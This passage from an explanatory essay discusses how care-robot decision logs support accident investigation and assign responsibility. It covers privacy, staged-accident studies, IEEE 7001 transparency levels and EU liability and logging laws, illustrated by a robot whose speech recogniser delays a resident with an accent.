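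Sound is the hardest case. *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends storing both the raw audio and the speech recogniser's text, ideally for every spoken command. For room 7, comparing the two would show whether the recogniser had misheard a clear request, but the log would also keep whatever his visitor was saying at the time.

The record for room 7 needs only a confidence score and a waiting time, not the resident's accent, to show that the planner delayed him for a reason that was not permitted. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Ethical Black Box in the Context of Human-Robot Dialogue* outlines a recorder whose design considers people's age, gender, dialect and socioeconomic status. Labels for these traits would make it easier to compare groups, but they would also create a sensitive file on everyone who speaks to the robot.

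Privacy and tamper evidence can conflict, because deleting an image from a hash-chained record breaks the chain. Storing the image in a separate file, with only its hash in the record, avoids this. The home can then delete the image after a few days and still verify the chain. If an image is kept for an investigation, its hash shows whether anyone has edited it. Li linked the original recordings to the log in a similar way.

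The decision records need protection too, even without sound or images. "Low glucose: true" beside a room number is medical data, and a month of requests shows when a resident sleeps, eats and feels unwell. The home could replace room numbers with codes and give the key to someone other than the robot's maintainer. The maintainer could then check response times and missed deadlines without learning who is ill.

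## Who can be held responsible on the strength of the log?

A log can show which rule fired, what evidence the robot used and what it did next. This is rarely enough to hold anyone responsible, because the log does not show whether the rule was justified or who should have noticed a missing rule. Investigators must learn that from people and documents such as test reports. New EU laws require some robots to keep logs, and they help injured people obtain those logs. But the laws mostly concern physical safety, so they largely do not cover unfairness such as an unfair queue for water.

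### Staged accidents

Accident investigators try to establish what happened, why, and how to stop it happening again. The RoboTIPS project staged robot accidents to find out how such investigations would work in practice.

On his blog, Winfield describes a pilot from April 2022, in which a Pepper robot should have called for help when an elderly man collapsed at home. Volunteers played the man, the neighbour who found him, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the homes. Only the man knew the whole story in advance, so the others came to the scene as real witnesses would. Two more volunteers investigated by inspecting the robot and the room, reading the robot's log and interviewing all five people. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, even though some of the testimony was unreliable. In July 2022, RoboTIPS ran the full version with one expert in accident investigation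 and one in robot safety, who also reached the right answer.

These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. Winfield withheld the detailed findings so that the team could reuse the scenario, and nobody investigated the same accident without the log.

For the second accident, in June 2023, the team staged only the investigation, because the harm was psychological. In the story, a girl had become too attached to her robot dog, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The investigators used the testimony and the log together to find the cause of the misbehaviour.

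The 2024 exoskeleton accident shows most clearly what each kind of evidence contributed. The investigators had two accidents to explain, the scuffle and the later fall, and they realised this only by talking to the witnesses.

| Question | What the recorder showed | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Did the wearer push his colleague? | no arm movement, but the muscle readings were missing | conflicting accounts |
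| Why did he fall? | all values went to zero, so the power had failed | he was lifting a box |
| Should he have been working? | nothing | his manager had advised a break, and he had not waited for a new supervisor |

The investigators later thought they should have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions. But Winfield and colleagues report that the investigators also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. In the care home, an investigator who had read the log might ask the developer why the planner ranks people by confidence score. Only the resident in room 7 could tell the investigator that he had given up asking for water in the evenings, because the log doesn't show requests he never made.

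### What witnesses forget

People's memories have gaps too, including about the robot. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), Webb, Dumitru and colleagues interviewed 22 people online in November 2020. Each participant played a 70-year-old who finds a neighbour, Rose, on the floor near her assistance robot. The interviewer narrated the story, showed drawings of each scene and let participants decide what to do. Whenever a participant spoke to the robot, it asked for help and reported that it could not connect to the internet.

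The interviewer then moved the story to the next day, when the manager asks what happened. Several participants did not mention that the robot had spoken to them or moved closer, even when the interviewer asked directly about the robot. Yet the lost connection, which a log would have recorded, was the main clue to why nobody had received an alarm.

The participants looked at drawings on a screen at home, and Webb and colleagues suspect that some were not concentrating fully. But participants had to remember the scene for only a few minutes, while a real witness might wait days for an interview.

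### Transparency levels for investigators

IEEE 7001 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets separate levels for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that became the published standard. In shortened form, its levels for accident investigators are:

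| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing |
| 1 | a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | a log in an existing open or industry format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | tools for displaying the log |

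The levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet the first three. The exoskeleton's recorder came closest to level 2, and its investigators asked for the kind of display tool that level 5 requires. Level 3 was difficult in 2021 because no standard log format existed for robots in general. The draft format for the ethical black box appeared a year later and could fill that gap if completed.

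One worked example in the draft, a fictional vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, stops at level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A robot that decides whom to serve first needs level 4, because a biased delay and a legitimate one can differ only in the reason for the delay.

The standard does not require manufacturers to go that far. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups, and providing a manual meets level 1 for users. A robot with a good manual and no log could therefore comply, although Winfield and colleagues note that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading.

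The levels for lawyers and expert witnesses concern the company more than the robot. They include certified quality management, an assessment of ethical risks and, at higher levels, a complete audit trail of both. These documents are more useful than the robot's log for deciding who should have foreseen a problem. A risk assessment that mentions accents would show that the manufacturer knew about the danger. If accents are missing from it, the manufacturer could be asked why they were left out.

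### Legal duties to keep a log

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III contains two duties to keep records:

- A machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or settings, whether or not anyone authorised them. Its log of these interventions, and of the versions of its safety software, must cover five years after each upload.
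- If a machine's behaviour can evolve by itself and it operates with varying levels of autonomy, it must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems. The manufacturer must design it to retain these data for one year.

The second duty may not apply to a module with fixed rules, because its behaviour does not evolve. Both records serve only to show a national authority that the machine meets the regulation's requirements. The regulation gives a resident's family no right to see the records.

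A care home should record every change to its robots' rules, including rules unrelated to safety. Vanderelst and Winfield have warned that people can misuse the mechanisms that make a robot ethical, and a changed rule may be the only evidence of that misuse.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets broader logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws.

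Under the Digital Omnibus, the Act's logging articles no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements reflecting specified parts of the Act to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The specified parts include automatic logging and the supplier's duty to keep logs, but not the duties of organisations that use a system. A care home that uses a drinks robot may therefore never have its own duty under these laws to keep the log.

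However, if a robot infers distress from a resident's face or voice and this counts as emotion recognition, the Act's duties would apply directly to both the supplier and the home from December 2027.

### Getting the log after an injury

An injured resident usually cannot read the log, which may be on the manufacturer's server. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, deals with this problem. It covers products, including software, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect, and the claimant does not have to prove negligence. To get the evidence:

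1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require a form that is easy to understand.
3. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. The manufacturer can try to disprove this.

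The claimant must still prove the damage. The court presumes that the defect caused it if the damage is typical of that kind of defect.

A manufacturer that never kept a log has nothing to withhold, so this presumption may not help against it. Other parts of the directive reduce the advantage of keeping no records. A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely.

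An injured person has three years to start a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the log may not last that long. The Machinery Regulation requires the record of safety decisions to be kept for only one year, and a care home that followed the storage plan for its memory card would have only 30 days of decisions. The home should therefore copy the log as soon as it learns of an injury.

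The directive takes effect through national laws. Reed Smith's *EU product liability directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished with this process and twelve other member states, including Germany, as having prepared drafts. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that new rules covering apps, software and AI apply from 9 December.

### Which duties reach bias?

Most of these duties reach bias only when it affects someone's physical safety.

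| Law | What it requires | Does it cover a biased drinks queue? |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | records of software changes and safety decisions | only as far as safety software is involved |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | automatic logs, kept for at least six months | no, unless the robot also has a listed use |
| New AI requirements for machinery | for the Commission to decide | unclear |
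| Product Liability Directive | disclosure of evidence in a claim for damage | only if somebody is injured or loses property or data |
| Directive on racial and ethnic discrimination | justification of the disadvantage, but no log | yes, if it disadvantages an ethnic group |

The third row is unclear for two reasons. First, the AI Act's requirements address bias, but the Commission must turn them into health and safety requirements. Second, these will cover only high-risk AI, and the Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the Omnibus, functions such as user assistance, service efficiency and convenience do not count as safety functions, and a manufacturer could plausibly describe the drinks queue in those words.

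The Digital Omnibus also allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it does not require them to do so. This provision is not among the few articles of the AI Act that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a claim depends on the kind of damage a fault causes. The Next Web (2022) gives the example of a care robot that misses a person's call for help after a fall, perhaps because it has trouble interpreting their speech. If the robot failed to understand the resident in room 7 because of his accent, and he lay injured for hours, he could claim compensation and demand the log. He could do neither if the same fault only delayed his water by half an hour every day, because the directive's list of damage does not include discrimination.

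The resident would have to rely on discrimination law. Under the EU's directive on racial and ethnic discrimination, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that it did not discriminate. The home would then want a good log for its own defence, even though the directive does not require one. But the resident would have difficulty finding those first facts, because the home has the log.

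An earlier proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to get evidence in other claims about harm from AI, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that lawmakers are split on the idea.

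### Who is responsible for the accent case?

Suppose the log for November contains 60 records like the one for room 7. In each, the planner puts the resident's request behind newer ones because the request has a low confidence score, and the 30-minute rule eventually sends the robot to him. An investigator would know which rule fired and that it corrected the planner every time. The log would not show why somebody chose 30 minutes instead of 15, whether anyone had tested the speech recogniser with his accent, or whether the home knew about the ranking.

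The manufacturer seems mostly responsible for the early delays. It built a planner that moves people down the queue when the robot is unsure what they said. Speech recognisers were known to have trouble with some accents, and a test with a few dozen recorded voices would probably have revealed the problem. It was also easy to fix, since the robot could have asked the resident to repeat himself.

The rule author's responsibility depends on what they knew. The author might work for the manufacturer, the home or a consultancy. An author who was never told that the planner used confidence scores could hardly have written a rule about them. But an author who put "unclear request: serve later" on the list of permitted reasons would have approved the bias in writing and would share much of the blame.

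The care home provides the service, so a discrimination claim would probably be against the home, even if the manufacturer caused the problem. The home's share of the moral responsibility grows with what it knows. Once the flags or a complaint had shown that the same man kept waiting, the home could have switched the robot to order of arrival. If it left the robot unchanged for another month, it would be mainly responsible for his waits during that month.

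A record of rule changes could alter this judgement. If it showed that the home had raised the limit from 15 minutes to 30 to save the robot's battery, the home would be responsible from the start for the longer waits. Under the Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Changing a time limit for water probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but removing the rule about low glucose might.

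The staff come last. A carer who passed the robot in the corridor could not see its queue. The person who reviewed the flags in the evening had a better chance of noticing the problem, but at the error rates assumed earlier, about ten of the eleven flags each day would be false. Getting used to dismissing such flags is a mistake that the home and the manufacturer should have expected. A reviewer would share the blame if they had recognised the pattern and had the authority to act, but did nothing.

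### Is anybody responsible for a machine that learns?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it behaves, but neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has learned from its surroundings.

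The argument is weak for a module with fixed rules, because its developers can read the rules and run them on any combination of conditions before the robot starts work. Under rule S2, the robot tells a patient with a sore knee to carry on exercising. This follows from the order of the rule's clauses, and a careful reader could have found the fault in advance.

The argument that nobody could have predicted the error is stronger for trained parts such as the speech recogniser, because nobody could have known that it would give one particular request a score of 0.60. But a manufacturer can be responsible without being able to predict each error. If it knows that its recogniser will misjudge some voices, it can limit the consequences, and it is responsible if it doesn't try. People judge the owner of a dog that bites in much the same way, without expecting the owner to have known when it would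 happen.

A large model might respond to an unusual scene in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, and then perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The law can still make someone pay, because a claim under the Product Liability Directive does not depend on negligence. However, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to discover the defect. This defence would not cover a problem as well known as accents, and member states may have kept or removed it in their own laws where the directive allows.

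With oversight modules, a more common difficulty may be that many people each contribute a little to the harm. The developer wanted to avoid wrong deliveries, the rule author thought half an hour was a reasonable limit, the home trusted the manufacturer, and the reviewer had ten false flags to get through. Each choice is defensible by itself, but together they leave one man thirsty every afternoon. A log makes it easier to work out who is responsible only if it also covers the choices people made before the robot arrived.

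### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

A robot's log could direct blame toward the people it names. It might record that an alert reached a nurse at 14:08 and that she acknowledged it at 14:26. It would not include the meeting three years earlier at which a developer decided to rank requests by confidence score. Someone who reads only the log will find an 18-minute delay and only the nurse's name.

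A log can also help clear the person closest to an accident. In the exoskeleton scenario, the senior manager suspected that the wearer had been upset after the scuffle and had made a wrong movement. The recorder showed that the power had failed, which supported the wearer's account that the device had stopped responding. Without that evidence, the investigators might have blamed his state of mind and looked no further. They still criticised the wearer for working without a supervisor, but they also recommended a fail-safe so that a loss of power could not freeze the exoskeleton under load, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

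A better log would record how many other alerts the nurse had open and how many had been false that day, to put her delay in context. It should also record who signed off on rule changes and known faults, just as it records who acknowledged each alert. The home should keep the manufacturer's test results with the log, so that an investigator who asks for either receives both.

The Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers less reason to blame staff. If a defect and a nurse's mistake together injure a resident, the mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the resident, although national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from others. An employer can still discipline the nurse on the basis of two time stamps, so she or her representative should be able to see the whole log first.
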